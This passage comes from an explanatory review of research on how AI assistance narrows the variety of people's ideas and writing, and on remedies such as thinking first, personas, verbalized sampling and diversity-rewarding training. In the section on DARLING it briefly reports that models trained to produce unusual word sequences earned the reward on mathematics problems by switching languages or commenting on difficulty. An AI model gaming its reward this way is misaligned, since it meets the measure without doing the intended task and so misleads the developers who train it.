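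The benefit of personalization depends on the assumption that a personal model learns its user's style without steering them toward a different one. The paper also measures how much writers differ from each other, not how varied each writer's own work is. In the study by Matz and colleagues, personalized agents preserved more of the differences between people but often narrowed what each person chose.

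Experiments with models alone suggest that their output can narrow when it is fed back into them. In one, described in Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026), AI systems repeatedly described and regenerated their own images, which drifted toward bland stock pictures although nobody retrained the systems. Hodel (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of training data among different numbers of models and retrained them on model output for ten rounds. Groups of several models performed better in the long run than a single dominant one, including when the training data mixed human and AI text. But people can reject what a model offers and bring in new experiences, which a closed loop of models can't do.

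### When less variety is a loss

Duplicates hurt a group most when it is searching for one outstanding idea. By the annotators' counts from Nguyen and colleagues, twenty unaided answers contain about 7.5 distinct hypotheses, while twenty copied answers contain about 1.8. If each distinct hypothesis independently had a 5% chance of being a breakthrough, the group would have a 32% chance of finding one among the unaided answers and a 9% chance among the copied ones. Each copied hypothesis would need a 19% chance of success, nearly four times as high, to make up for the duplicates.

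A higher average rating therefore doesn't show that AI helps such a search. A publisher looking for one remarkable book may do worse with 100 competent manuscripts that share a plot than with 100 uneven ones that have different plots. A teacher who wants every pupil to write a competent story may prefer the competent set, even if the plots are the same.

People improve tools and practices over generations by copying what works and adding changes, a process called cumulative cultural evolution. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) argues that reliance on AI could slow this process across whole cultures, because if everyone copies from the same narrow set, there are fewer new variants to select from. Short experiments on stories and product ideas can't test this long-run prediction.

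When a question has a right answer, as with the tax bills in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people lose nothing by agreeing on that answer. But varied answers can still help when a group combines them, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out.

Suppose 100 people estimate the same tax bill and are typically off by $500 in unrelated directions. Their average is typically off by only $50. Suppose a model then cuts each person's typical error to $200, but half the variance of those errors comes from a mistake in the model's advice that everyone shares. The average is now typically off by about $142. It is worse even though each person's estimate is better, because averaging can't remove a shared mistake. Someone who needs to estimate only their own tax bill is better off using the model. A forecasting team that averages its members' estimates might do better to collect them before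 anyone consults the model.

Agreement can also have value in itself. Shared conventions make a scientific paper easier to read, and products that work together can benefit from a common design. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) argues that more uniform knowledge within a field could also make it easier to combine with knowledge from other fields, much as standard parts are easier to assemble. In the paper's account, this benefit depends on how people use AI, because someone has to look for the new combinations, and a person who accepts the model's default answer won't find them.

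### Why culture may resist uniformity

Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, says that some large-scale measures of variety, such as the number of languages, have fallen during globalization, while new small-scale cultures have kept emerging (刘, 2026, *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化*, a Chinese news report on the debate). On this view, people who share a global language and the same popular films can still form new musical scenes, hobbies and slang. Acerbi also co-wrote *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues), which argues that generative machines can add to the variety of cultural traits.

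The history of globalization gives reason to doubt that one shared technology will make everyone alike, but it also shows that some kinds of diversity can survive while others are permanently lost. A new online community, for example, doesn't replace a language that no one speaks any more. A language model also differs from a global film or a trade route because it writes part of what each person says, including what members of a small community say to each other.

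People's wish to be distinctive could also counteract the narrowing. The Chinese report describes people who avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI because they fear readers will think a machine wrote their work. "Delve" seems to be one such word. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" became less frequent in scientific abstracts after March and April 2024, when researchers identified them as signs of AI use.

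Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, tracked words associated with AI across 14,262 papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23 over the same years. Of 17 words that earlier research had linked to AI, 11 had more than doubled in use by 2024, and six were still more than double their earlier level in 2026. The papers' overall vocabulary, however, grew more varied.

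The use of "delve" may have fallen because the models changed, rather than because writers avoided the word. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* reports that later GPT versions removed "delve" when they edited text and used it less than people do. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, since developers could read the same research as writers. But the use of "underscore" kept rising after researchers had identified it as a word that models favor, which would be odd if avoidance were the main cause.

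Even if people do avoid what AI overuses, this might restore little variety. If everyone stops using "delve", they have all made the same change, and their texts may be as alike as before. People can also avoid only what they recognize, and an idea repeated across thousands of private chats is much harder to spot than an overused word.

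## Changing when and how people use the model

People can think of an idea before asking the model for one, use the model only for wording, or have it generate questions instead of answers. Experiments suggest that some of these approaches preserve much more of the diversity of ideas across a group than others. Most require extra effort from the user or sacrifice some of the improvement in quality that AI would otherwise bring.

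### Leaving only the explanation to the model

The metaphor experiment in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* directly compares using AI to generate ideas with using it to refine them. Mengchen Dong and Hiromu Yakura asked 644 people to describe four experiences, such as sitting through a boring class or living in a messy room, by giving a metaphor for how each one felt and a short explanation. About half were native English speakers, and the others had 34 native languages between them.

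One group wrote without AI. In the AI ideation group, GPT-4o offered five metaphors with explanations, which writers could use, change or ignore. In the AI refinement group, writers had to supply their own metaphor first, and GPT-4o then suggested five explanations for it. The table shows how similar each metaphor was, on average, to the other metaphors its group wrote about the same experience.

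| Similarity of metaphors | No AI | AI ideation | AI refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Using AI to generate ideas made metaphors more alike, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations for native speakers and 0.4 for non-native speakers. These effects are close to the average that de Rooij and Biskjaer found across many studies. Using AI for refinement made no detectable difference.

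The design partly determines the result for refinement. The scores cover only the metaphors, which the model was not supposed to write in the refinement group. So the experiment shows that people who expect help with an explanation still think of varied metaphors, but not that a model can edit an idea without making it more like other people's.

When Dong and Yakura scored each metaphor together with its explanation, refinement no longer preserved diversity. Similarity among native speakers rose by 0.046 with refinement and 0.028 with ideation, a difference that was not significant. The model's suggested explanations were two or three sentences long, so they probably influenced the combined embedding more than the metaphor did.

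Dong and Yakura conclude that refinement keeps ideas varied but makes their expression more alike. However, explanations can also be alike in content. Suppose one writer compares a dull class to a delayed train and another compares it to watching ice melt. If the model suggests to both that time seemed to stop, their different metaphors have the same explanation. An embedding can't distinguish this overlap in content from a shared style.

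Refinement also brought smaller benefits. A separate group of 351 people rated the metaphors on 100-point scales without knowing whether AI had helped. Native speakers' scores for novelty and surprise rose by 4.8 points with ideation and 2.9 with refinement. Their scores for how well the metaphor fitted and how well they explained it rose by about three points with either kind of help. Non-native speakers' scores for fit and explanation rose by 3.7 points with ideation, but by no detectable amount with refinement. A non-native speaker who wanted higher ratings would therefore have had a reason to choose ideation, even though it made the group's ideas more alike.

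### Native languages and simulated writers

Without AI, non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than native speakers'. This advantage remained when people used AI for refinement, but it was too small to detect when they used AI for ideation. The experiment doesn't establish that AI ideation reduced the advantage, because the test for a reduction was not significant (p = 0.284).

Non-native speakers in the two AI groups could talk to the model in their own language and submit an English translation. Of 228 people, 84 did so. Their metaphors had the lowest average similarity, at 0.421, compared with 0.427 for non-native speakers who used English and 0.442 for native speakers. Dong and Yakura suggest that people who think in their own language can draw on its particular metaphors before translating them.

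This result is exploratory. People chose which language to use, so those who chose their own language may have differed from the others in ways that affected their metaphors. The difference between the two groups of non-native speakers is also tiny, at 0.006. In the supplement, however, the example prompt for non-native speakers in the refinement group tells the model to suggest whole metaphors. This is probably a printing error, since their metaphors stayed nearly as varied as those of non-native speakers without AI.

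Dong and Yakura also tested whether a model could replace the varied group of writers. For each participant, they wrote a persona based on details such as age, education, income and native language, then asked three models to do the same tasks in that role. Every simulated group produced less varied metaphors than every human group, including the people who used AI ideation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest, producing metaphors 75.3% as diverse as those people wrote without AI. If diversity is 1 minus similarity, the scores are about 0.44 for the model and 0.59 for people without AI.

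Having personas work in the participants' native languages increased variety, but not enough to match any human group. Raising the temperature also increased variety up to a point. Only GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2 went beyond that point, and about one in seven of its words was gibberish.

Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, got more variety from simulated people than from real ones, but they mixed five models in one group and gave the personas distinctive interests. Personas built only from demographic facts may leave out too much of what makes one person's ideas different from another's.

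### Thinking before asking

A simpler change is to delay using the model. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for ideas to support a health claim, for example that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to save at least three ideas of their own first.

| Average | Model from the start | Own ideas first |
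|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the model's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Number of ideas | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Sense of ownership (out of 7) | 3.97 | 4.99 |
| Time taken | 9 min 35 s | 11 min 51 s |

People who thought first, before using the model, had ideas that overlapped less with the model's and felt more ownership of their work. The difference in the number of ideas was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063). Starting with the model also lowered people's confidence in their own creativity. One participant found the AI's ideas so good, and so close to what they had been thinking, that it was hard to come up with anything more creative.

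The reduction in overlap may be smaller than it looks. Qin and colleagues scored each idea by measuring its similarity to every suggestion the person had received, then taking the length of the vector of those similarities. That score rises with the number of suggestions, even if the idea is no closer to any one of them. People who had the model from the start may simply have requested more suggestions.

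Thinking first didn't detectably change how varied each person's own list was, and it took about 24% more time. It is reasonable to expect thinking first to make different people's lists less alike, because people start from different knowledge and experience, but Qin and colleagues didn't measure this.

Dong and Yakura also cite *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, by Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, as evidence for thinking first. That paper is a simulation with no human participants. It compares using AI as a complement, which offers suggestions while the person does most of the work, with using it as a substitute, which does most of the work itself. It doesn't compare different orders of use.

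In the simulation, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Results vary, and a few learners surpass the person they copied. If the best person's skill is z, α sets how far learners tend to fall short and β sets how much their results vary, then

average learner = z − α + 0.58β

best of N learners ≈ z − α + β(ln N + 0.58).

In the main comparison, complement use cuts α by 20% and β by 5%, and substitute use cuts both by half. The table shows the effect on 100 learners if α is 5 and β is 1 (values chosen only for illustration).

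| Skill compared with the previous best | No AI | Complement | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average learner | −4.4 | −3.5 | −2.2 |
| Best of 100 learners | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.1 |

A typical learner does best with substitute use. But the group improves when its best learner surpasses the previous best, which happens faster with complement use because results vary more. In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, complement users overtook substitute users after 18 generations of learning. Substitute use still took over when people freely copied the habits of more skilled individuals. Complement use could survive only if people learned mostly within their own separate groups.

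Zhong and colleagues assume that using the model as a substitute for one's own thinking reduces variety more than other uses do, so their simulation isn't evidence that it does. The simulation does suggest that telling people to think for themselves may not be enough, because those who let the model do the work get better results in the short run.

### After the first idea

Thinking first can fail if the model then rewrites the idea. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel randomly assigned 486 people to find new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors, with or without help from GPT-4.1. Three groups first wrote an idea alone. The model then rewrote the idea for one group, suggested alternatives and improvements for another, and, for the third, offered analogies from other fields and asked questions about how to develop it.

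| What the model did | Change in diversity from first idea to final idea | Quality compared with no AI (d) | Mental effort compared with rewriting (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the idea | −0.09 | +0.55 | – |
| Made suggestions | −0.03 | +0.13 (not significant) | +0.78 |
| Asked questions | +0.07 | +0.36 | +0.86 |

Questions made the ideas more varied, but they improved quality less than rewriting did and took much more effort. One participant proposed using a car's cameras for video calls, then turned the idea into a security system after the model pointed out that the cameras could see in low light and infrared. In a sample of 20 conversations from the rewriting group, 90% of people accepted the model's version without developing it further.

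The changes in the table come from comparing each final idea with the average first idea, so a shift shared by all the ideas could look like an increase in diversity. Comparing the final ideas with each other avoids this problem, and by that measure the ideas were also more diverse with questions than with rewriting (d = 0.76).

A fourth group could chat freely with GPT-4.1, without having to write an idea first. Their ideas were as varied as the question group's but not detectably better than those of people without AI. Open-ended use therefore doesn't always reduce variety compared with a more structured process.

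The first version of the experiment limited the rewriting group's initial ideas to ten words, which left the model more to fill in. The researchers repeated the study with 640 people inventing products for university students, with the same word limit for everyone, and reached the same conclusions.

People can also choose the problem and leave the solution to the model. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, this produced the second most varied ideas of the strategies tested.

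### One person in a chain of AI steps

AI systems can now complete a whole writing project in stages, with little human involvement. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested where one human role would add the most variety. Each story went through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. The study covered 427 versions of stories, and 333 people took part in the writing. GPT-4 Turbo, an old model by October 2026, handled the AI stages.

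Stories written entirely by people, with a different person at each stage, had an average diversity of 0.53, compared with 0.19 for stories written entirely by AI. Two AI stories, written separately from the same prompt, both featured a researcher who treated a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. But people rated the AI stories more creative, at 5.10 out of 7 compared with 4.35 for the human stories.

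| Human role | AI stages after the last human contribution | Diversity of final stories |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 | 0.36 |
| Writing the draft | 4 | 0.28 |
| Reviewing both times | 1 | 0.21 |
| Revising both times | 0 | 0.40 |

When people contribute early, some of the diversity they add survives later AI steps. By a rough calculation from the reported averages, stories with a human plan kept about 70% of their initial diversity advantage over all-AI stories, and stories with a human draft kept a little under half. The people who wrote drafts were following an AI's plan, so they may have had less influence over the story's basic shape.

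Li and colleagues observe that most elements of the human plans remained in the later versions, but they have no measurements to support this because they systematically coded story elements only in the all-human and all-AI chains. If they are right, much of the decline may have come from the AI's wording, as it may have in the metaphor experiment.

Reviewing added almost no variety, because the AI reviser often did not follow the advice. Revising added the most variety, but people revised twice and no AI changed the text afterward. Revising also took more work than writing one plan. The revised stories were rated less creative than the reviewed ones (4.54 compared with 5.33), but the difference was not statistically significant. Stories with a human plan also did not differ significantly in creativity from all-AI stories. With about 24 stories per arrangement, the study could have missed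 a moderate loss of quality.

Planning is therefore a promising use of limited human time, and it didn't detectably reduce people's enjoyment. But the planners never saw the finished stories, whereas in ordinary use, someone who wrote a plan could then restore anything distinctive the AI had removed.

### Showing people which ideas are common

*Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) describes an interface that shows users which answers a model tends to give. When a user enters a request, the system has a model answer it 12 times, turns the answers into embeddings and plots them on a map. A yellow zone marks where the answers cluster. Users can add their own draft to see how close it is to that zone.

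A slider then lets them ask for something less typical. For each possible next word, the system combines the scores from a larger and a smaller model:

new score = larger model's score − λ × smaller model's score,

where the slider sets λ between 0 and 1.5. Words that both models favor lose the most. The system also penalizes phrases that recur in the 12 answers and blocks very unlikely words, without which the text became nonsense.

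In computer tests on creative requests, a strong setting of 1.2 raised the average distance from the typical answer from 0.27 to 0.50. Across all kinds of requests, the answers also matched what the user had asked for somewhat less closely. Users must also wait for the system to produce 12 answers before they can see the map.

In the much more limited user test, sixteen people who regularly used AI for creative work rated ready-made answers to three tasks but did not write with the system themselves. On five-point scales, they rated answers from the strong setting as more useful than standard ones (3.60 compared with 3.10) and more coherent (3.92 compared with 3.48). The difference in originality was not significant. Each setting supplied only one answer per task, so the ratings may partly reflect those particular answers.

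The map was easy to misread. Before the researchers explained it, only four people understood that the yellow zone showed common answers, and six thought it showed the best ones. Someone who made that mistake would move toward the typical ideas the map was supposed to help them avoid. Khan and Wester recommend labeling the zone "common" to prevent this.

Eleven of the 16 participants said they would use answers from the strong setting for at least two of the three tasks, compared with three for the standard answers. The difference in willingness across the four versions was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.075). Only three people would turn the slider to its maximum, and half worried that too much divergence would spoil the text. These results show some interest in less typical answers, but they don't show that seeing the map makes people's own ideas more varied.

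### Writing down goals before asking for options

Suppose a pharmacist wants a new career. Before opening a chatbot, she writes down that she wants to spend two afternoons a week with her son, to teach, and to earn enough to keep her apartment. She also notes which goal she would give up first. Then she asks the model to question her about the list without adding to it, and only afterward asks for careers that might fit.

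None of these experiments measured people's goals, so applying their results to a career choice is an inference based on two similarities. Her goals, like a metaphor written without AI, come from her own circumstances before the model has suggested anything. A request based on those goals also gives the model details that most people's requests wouldn't contain.

She can also compare her later thinking with the list. Rahman and colleagues found that talking to a model could temporarily shift people's priorities toward achievement and influence, even when it had been told not to recommend anything. If salary moves to the top of her list after the conversation, she can ask herself whether she has learned something or just adopted the model's emphasis.

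Differences between goals and metaphors could weaken the inference. People form goals over years, partly from the same books, schools and advertisements, so many might write similar lists without any help. The pharmacist may also not know about some careers. If she treats her first list as final, she could rule out work she would have enjoyed. She might therefore also ask for a few options that don't meet one of her goals.

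This takes some time and effort at the start, and may slow her decision. Even if her goals remain distinctive, her career options may not be, because a model that usually suggests the same three jobs for "teaching" could give her much the same list as it gives thousands of other people who want to teach.

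## Making the model's suggestions more varied

The model may still suggest the same three jobs to the pharmacist as to everyone else who wants to teach. For more variety, she can change the model's settings, reword her request or consult a second model, and a developer can train the model to repeat itself less. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* compared many of these remedies on a single task, inventing physical products for college students that would sell for under $50. Its human benchmark was 200 ideas that MBA students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

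The first results show why a company might accept less varied ideas. College-age Americans rated how likely they were to buy each product. The average purchase probability was 40.4% for the students' ideas and 46.4% for ideas GPT-4 wrote from the same prompt, rising to 49.3% when the prompt also included six successful student ideas. GPT-4 wrote 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas, although it and the students each supplied 200. But its ideas were far more alike, with an average similarity of 0.41 to 0.43, compared with 0.22 for the students' ideas. When another model rewrote every idea in one neutral style, 80% to 90% of that gap remained, so most of it wasn't due to wording.

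### When everyone gets the same varied list

A remedy can make the suggestions each person sees more varied without making different people's choices more varied. Suppose 1,000 pharmacists ask a model to suggest a new career, and it suggests teaching to all of them. A better prompt then gets each of them the same five options: teaching, medical writing, drug regulation, public health and clinic management. If they all pick the first option, the chance that two of them choose differently is still zero. If 60% pick the first and the rest split evenly among the other four, the chance is 60%. It reaches 80% only if they choose at random.

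Collective diversity depends heavily on how much the first suggestion varies from one conversation to the next. In the product study, GPT-4o wrote 20 lists of 100 ideas, and 100 ideas drawn at random from all the lists had a diversity (1 minus their average similarity) of 0.679. When the researchers opened a new session for every idea, diversity fell to 0.452. The lower figure is closer to what happens when many people each ask for one idea.

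The first ideas that models suggest may be getting more alike. Deng and colleagues sorted ideas for fitness products into 28 categories, with each idea falling into one industry, one need and one product form. The first ideas from ten separate GPT-4o sessions covered an average of 8.7 categories, compared with 14.3 for ten people. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, covered only 4.2, where the minimum possible is three.

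Online shops can have a similar problem. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), most of the simulated recommender systems led each customer to explore more products, but the customers' combined purchases became less diverse.

### Raising the temperature

The easiest way to make the model's suggestions more varied is to raise the sampling temperature. In the product study, raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 1 increased diversity from 0.618 to 0.679, still well below the students' 0.773. At temperatures above 1, the output often became nonsense. Deng and colleagues also found that a higher temperature didn't make the model's ideas as varied as people's.

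*Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) shows a similar trade-off in word associations. At higher temperatures, models produced a wider range of associations for each cue word, but fewer of the ones people typically give. The variety at a given temperature also depends on the model. In 100 attempts per cue at a temperature of 1, a Qwen model produced fewer than five different first associations for every cue, while a Mistral model produced more than ten for three quarters of the cues.

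Jiang and colleagues tested a related setting, min-p, which discards words that are much less likely than the top candidate. The answers remained almost as similar, and they concluded that developers would have to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p may not increase diversity, and that changing the prompt reliably does. Their objection is fair, because the failure of one sampling setting is weak evidence about whether other simple remedies work.

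### Giving each session a different starting point

The product study varied the prompt in several ways. One gave GPT-4o a different student persona, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, in each of 20 sessions. Another added a design constraint to each session, such as folding flat to fit in an envelope. A third put a random Shakespeare sonnet before the request.

| What GPT-4o had to work with | Diversity |
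|---|---|
| Its own ideas, made "bolder" twice | 0.575 |
| The plain request | 0.679 |
| A random sonnet | 0.686 |
| Instructions to draft ideas, then make them bolder and more different | 0.698 |
| A random design constraint | 0.735 |
| A problem a student had identified | 0.739 |
| A random student persona | 0.757 |
| Students without AI, for comparison | 0.773 |

The sonnets added randomness but had nothing to do with products, and they barely helped. Personas and constraints helped much more, probably because they changed which problems and solutions were relevant, since a night-shift nurse, for example, needs different things from a member of a rocketry club.

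To test prompts based on problems students had identified, the researchers gave the model 100 student ideas, had it write ten other solutions to the problem behind each one, and kept one of the ten at random. Much of the variety presumably came from the students, who had chosen the problems. Prompting with random personas produced at least as much variety without any students, which makes it cheaper for a company, but neither method produced ideas as varied as the students' own. The scores measure only variety, not whether anyone would buy the products.

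Stranger prompts didn't always produce more varied ideas. The researchers tried five levels of eccentricity, and personas such as a Mars colonist or a sentient cloud produced less variety than ordinary students with different backgrounds. The strange personas' ideas differed from the students' but resembled one another. Constraints worked best when they were extreme but physically possible, such as fitting inside a walnut shell. Impossible constraints, such as running on happiness, were less effective.

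Deng and colleagues also found that ordinary personas worked best. They ran 99 GPT-4o sessions with randomly chosen personas, including a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. Together, these sessions covered 208 combinations of industry, need and product form. This was as many as 99 people covered and more than twice the 89 from plain sessions. Sessions with personas based on fitness entrepreneurs covered only 164. Deng and colleagues suggest that texts often mention such entrepreneurs together, so their names lead the model to similar ideas.

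Sessions with ordinary personas started further apart, but each one then explored less, because the persona stays in the prompt and influences every later idea. To counter this, Deng and colleagues had the model write short titles first, revise them to be more different from one another, and then expand them into full ideas. When the model used both these steps and ordinary personas, its ideas were more varied than people's. The personas target variety between lists, and the steps target variety within each one.

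Personas don't help on every task. The product study also reanalyzed business ideas that Boussioux and colleagues collected with GPT-4 for a 2024 paper. Random personas made those ideas more alike in all four comparisons, and in one of them average similarity rose from 0.465 to 0.560. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* reports that in the metaphor experiment, simulated writers with real people's backgrounds were still less varied than any human group. Users also need different personas for their ideas to become less alike, and they won't have them if a popular guide tells everyone to have the model answer as Steve Jobs.

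Asking the model for bolder ideas made them less varied. The researchers took 100 of the model's ideas and twice told it to make each one bolder, and diversity fell to 0.575. Many of the products ended up with similar features, especially scents. The model probably has a few typical ways to make an idea bolder, so it adds the same features to different ideas.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

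Zhang and colleagues attribute mode collapse to raters' preference for familiar text. Their proposed remedy, verbalized sampling, requires only a new prompt. The user asks the model for five answers and a probability for each. The user can also ask only for unlikely answers, such as those with probabilities below 0.10, and lowering that limit increases variety.

They reason that a request for one joke gets the most typical joke, while a request for a set of jokes with probabilities gets the most typical set. They argue that this set can resemble the range the model learned from raw text. The model writes the probabilities as part of its answer rather than reading them from its internal calculations, but they can still be informative. When Claude Sonnet 4 listed US states this way, its numbers closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text.

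In tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct prompting. Given the opening "Without a goodbye", the direct prompt produced three stories about a woman named Elara who had left her partner. Verbalized sampling produced stories about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

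Annotators also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One answer at a time | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list, while asking for probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from adding probabilities. On simple questions with many valid answers and a limit of 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage of the valid answers was 92.8% when the prompt asked for all of them and 87.2% when it also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, asking for probabilities raised coverage slightly, from 92.4% to 93.8%.

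Both kinds of list lowered the quality scores that another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the writing, though less when a larger model had written it. Having the model reason first, or extend the list over several turns, avoided this loss and improved quality in larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. *Sample What You Say* tested verbalized sampling on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and it removed at most 12% of the excess gap between the distribution the prompt requested and the one the model produced.

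Verbalized sampling recovers only part of the diversity that post-training removes. In one series of models, the diversity score for poems was 45.4% before post-training. After training on preferences, it was 10.8% with a direct request and about 30% with verbalized sampling.

These gains don't fully carry over to collective diversity, because the creative writing scores compare all the answers on every list, and people who always take the first answer would use only a fifth of them. An app could avoid this by picking one answer at random for each user. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they simulated people deciding how much to give to charity. At each turn, the program picked one of the model's candidate replies, either at random or according to the probability the model had stated for it, and the spread of donations came closer to that of real people.

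### Pooling models and generating more ideas

Using models from several companies costs more, and someone has to combine the results. The product study mixed 25 ideas each from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The mixture scored 0.763, which was not significantly different from the students' 0.773.

About three quarters of the pairs in such a pool combine ideas from different models. The reported scores imply an average diversity of about 0.77 for those pairs, the same as for pairs of student ideas. This is more encouraging than Wenger and Kenett's creativity tests, in which using models from different companies added little variety. But GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.756 by itself, so a firm already using it would have gained almost nothing from adding the other three. Pooling is mainly useful to a firm that doesn't know which model is best for its task.

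The study concludes that newer models are generally more varied, but its evidence for a trend is weak. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 0.585, lower than all but one of the other models, but it ran at a temperature of 0.7 while the others used their default settings, which may explain part of the difference. The lowest score, 0.495, came from the January 2025 model o3-mini, which kept proposing desk organizers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from June 2023, did as well as GPT-4o from August 2024. The newest model tested came out in February 2025, so the results don't conflict with those of Deng and colleagues, who got very similar first ideas from the later GPT-5.6 Sol.

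Another option is to generate far more ideas, because each extra one costs almost nothing. For each of the 200 student ideas, the researchers measured the distance to the closest idea from GPT-4o. As GPT-4o's pool grew from 100 to 1,000 ideas, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478, with no sign of leveling off. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell less, from 0.762 to 0.711.

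The researchers describe this as almost human-level coverage. That seems generous for a 12% reduction, and the distances don't show how close a second class of students would have come. But the ideas GPT-4 missed may not have had much commercial value. In the study's earlier comparison, the further a student's idea was from GPT-4's closest idea, the less likely people were to buy the product.

A large pool of ideas can help a company that has time to sort through it. But if many companies generate similar pools and select ideas with the same test of likely sales, they may still choose the same products.

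### Training models to be different

Only people with access to a model's parameters can retrain it, but retraining can vary the first reply without asking anything of users. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced a method called DARLING. During training, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a second model judges which of them mean the same thing. An answer's reward is

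reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.

In the DARLING paper's example, a model writes four jokes about programming, two of which rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3. The other two jokes differ from all the rest, so their diversity is 1. Suppose the bug jokes have a quality of 0.9 and the other two 0.7 (values invented for illustration). A reward for quality alone would favor the bug jokes, but DARLING multiplies quality by diversity, which gives the bug jokes 0.6 and the others 0.7. Training then makes the less common jokes more likely. A unique joke with a quality of zero would still get no reward.

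Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. The table compares DARLING with the same kind of training on quality alone. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, adjusted for length.

| | Distinct answers, 8B model | Win rate, 8B model | Distinct answers, 70B model | Win rate, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
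| Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

DARLING did better on both measures at both sizes. Li and colleagues suggest that rewarding variety makes a model explore more during training, which helps it find better answers. Before training, the larger model answered "Amazon" all four times they asked it where to shop for a leather wallet. After training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and then Bellroy again for a different reason.

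The gain in distinct answers may be smaller than it looks. The model that judged differences in training had learned from the same human annotations as the one used in the diversity test, so the training may have fitted those annotators' idea of difference. How the developer defines variety also matters. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual word sequences instead, the smaller model produced only 3.59 distinct answers. On mathematics problems, models earned this reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

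*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) tries to recover variety without new training by restoring some of a model's layers (its successive stages of processing) to their state before post-training. On questions with many correct answers, this produced more diverse answers than the comparison methods while keeping precision high. The advantage remained when every method also used verbalized sampling. *PRISM* (2026) argues that existing methods rarely let users get variety on demand, and trains models to provide it. This could matter in ordinary use because people want variety when brainstorming but not when checking a drug dose.

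### What happened when people used them

The clearest test with people involved using two models at once. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) analyzed essays by 247 people who each wrote one argumentative and one creative piece. Some wrote alone, some got brief feedback from either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and some got brief feedback from both. The two assistants had different roles. For the argumentative essays, one raised objections and the other checked logic and evidence.

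The average similarity of the essays' key points was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The small increase with one assistant was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the difference between one assistant and two was not (p = 0.065). The essays improved with either one or two assistants. Participants found a single assistant more helpful, and more of them felt overwhelmed or confused with two.

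Kumar and colleagues changed the number of models and their roles at the same time, so either could explain the result. But the people with a single assistant were split at random between the two companies' models, and their points still became more alike. Spreading users across two models therefore didn't prevent homogenization here, which suggests that the roles mattered. A mixture of more models might still prevent it.

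For most of the other remedies, researchers have tested only the model's output. The students in the product study never used any of its workflows, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Zhang and colleagues had people rate the variety of finished texts, and Li and colleagues relied mostly on models as judges. These tests show that a model can offer more varied suggestions, but people might ignore the unusual ones.

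None of these studies tested whether a remedy kept users' own preferences or goals varied. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest. It found that varying the language in which a model reasons broadened the range of values and cultural knowledge in its answers. But those values are expressed in the model's text, and a person who reads one answer sees only part of that range. Fitting answers to each user's existing tastes wouldn't necessarily solve this, since the personalized agents that Matz and colleagues tested often made less varied choices for each person.
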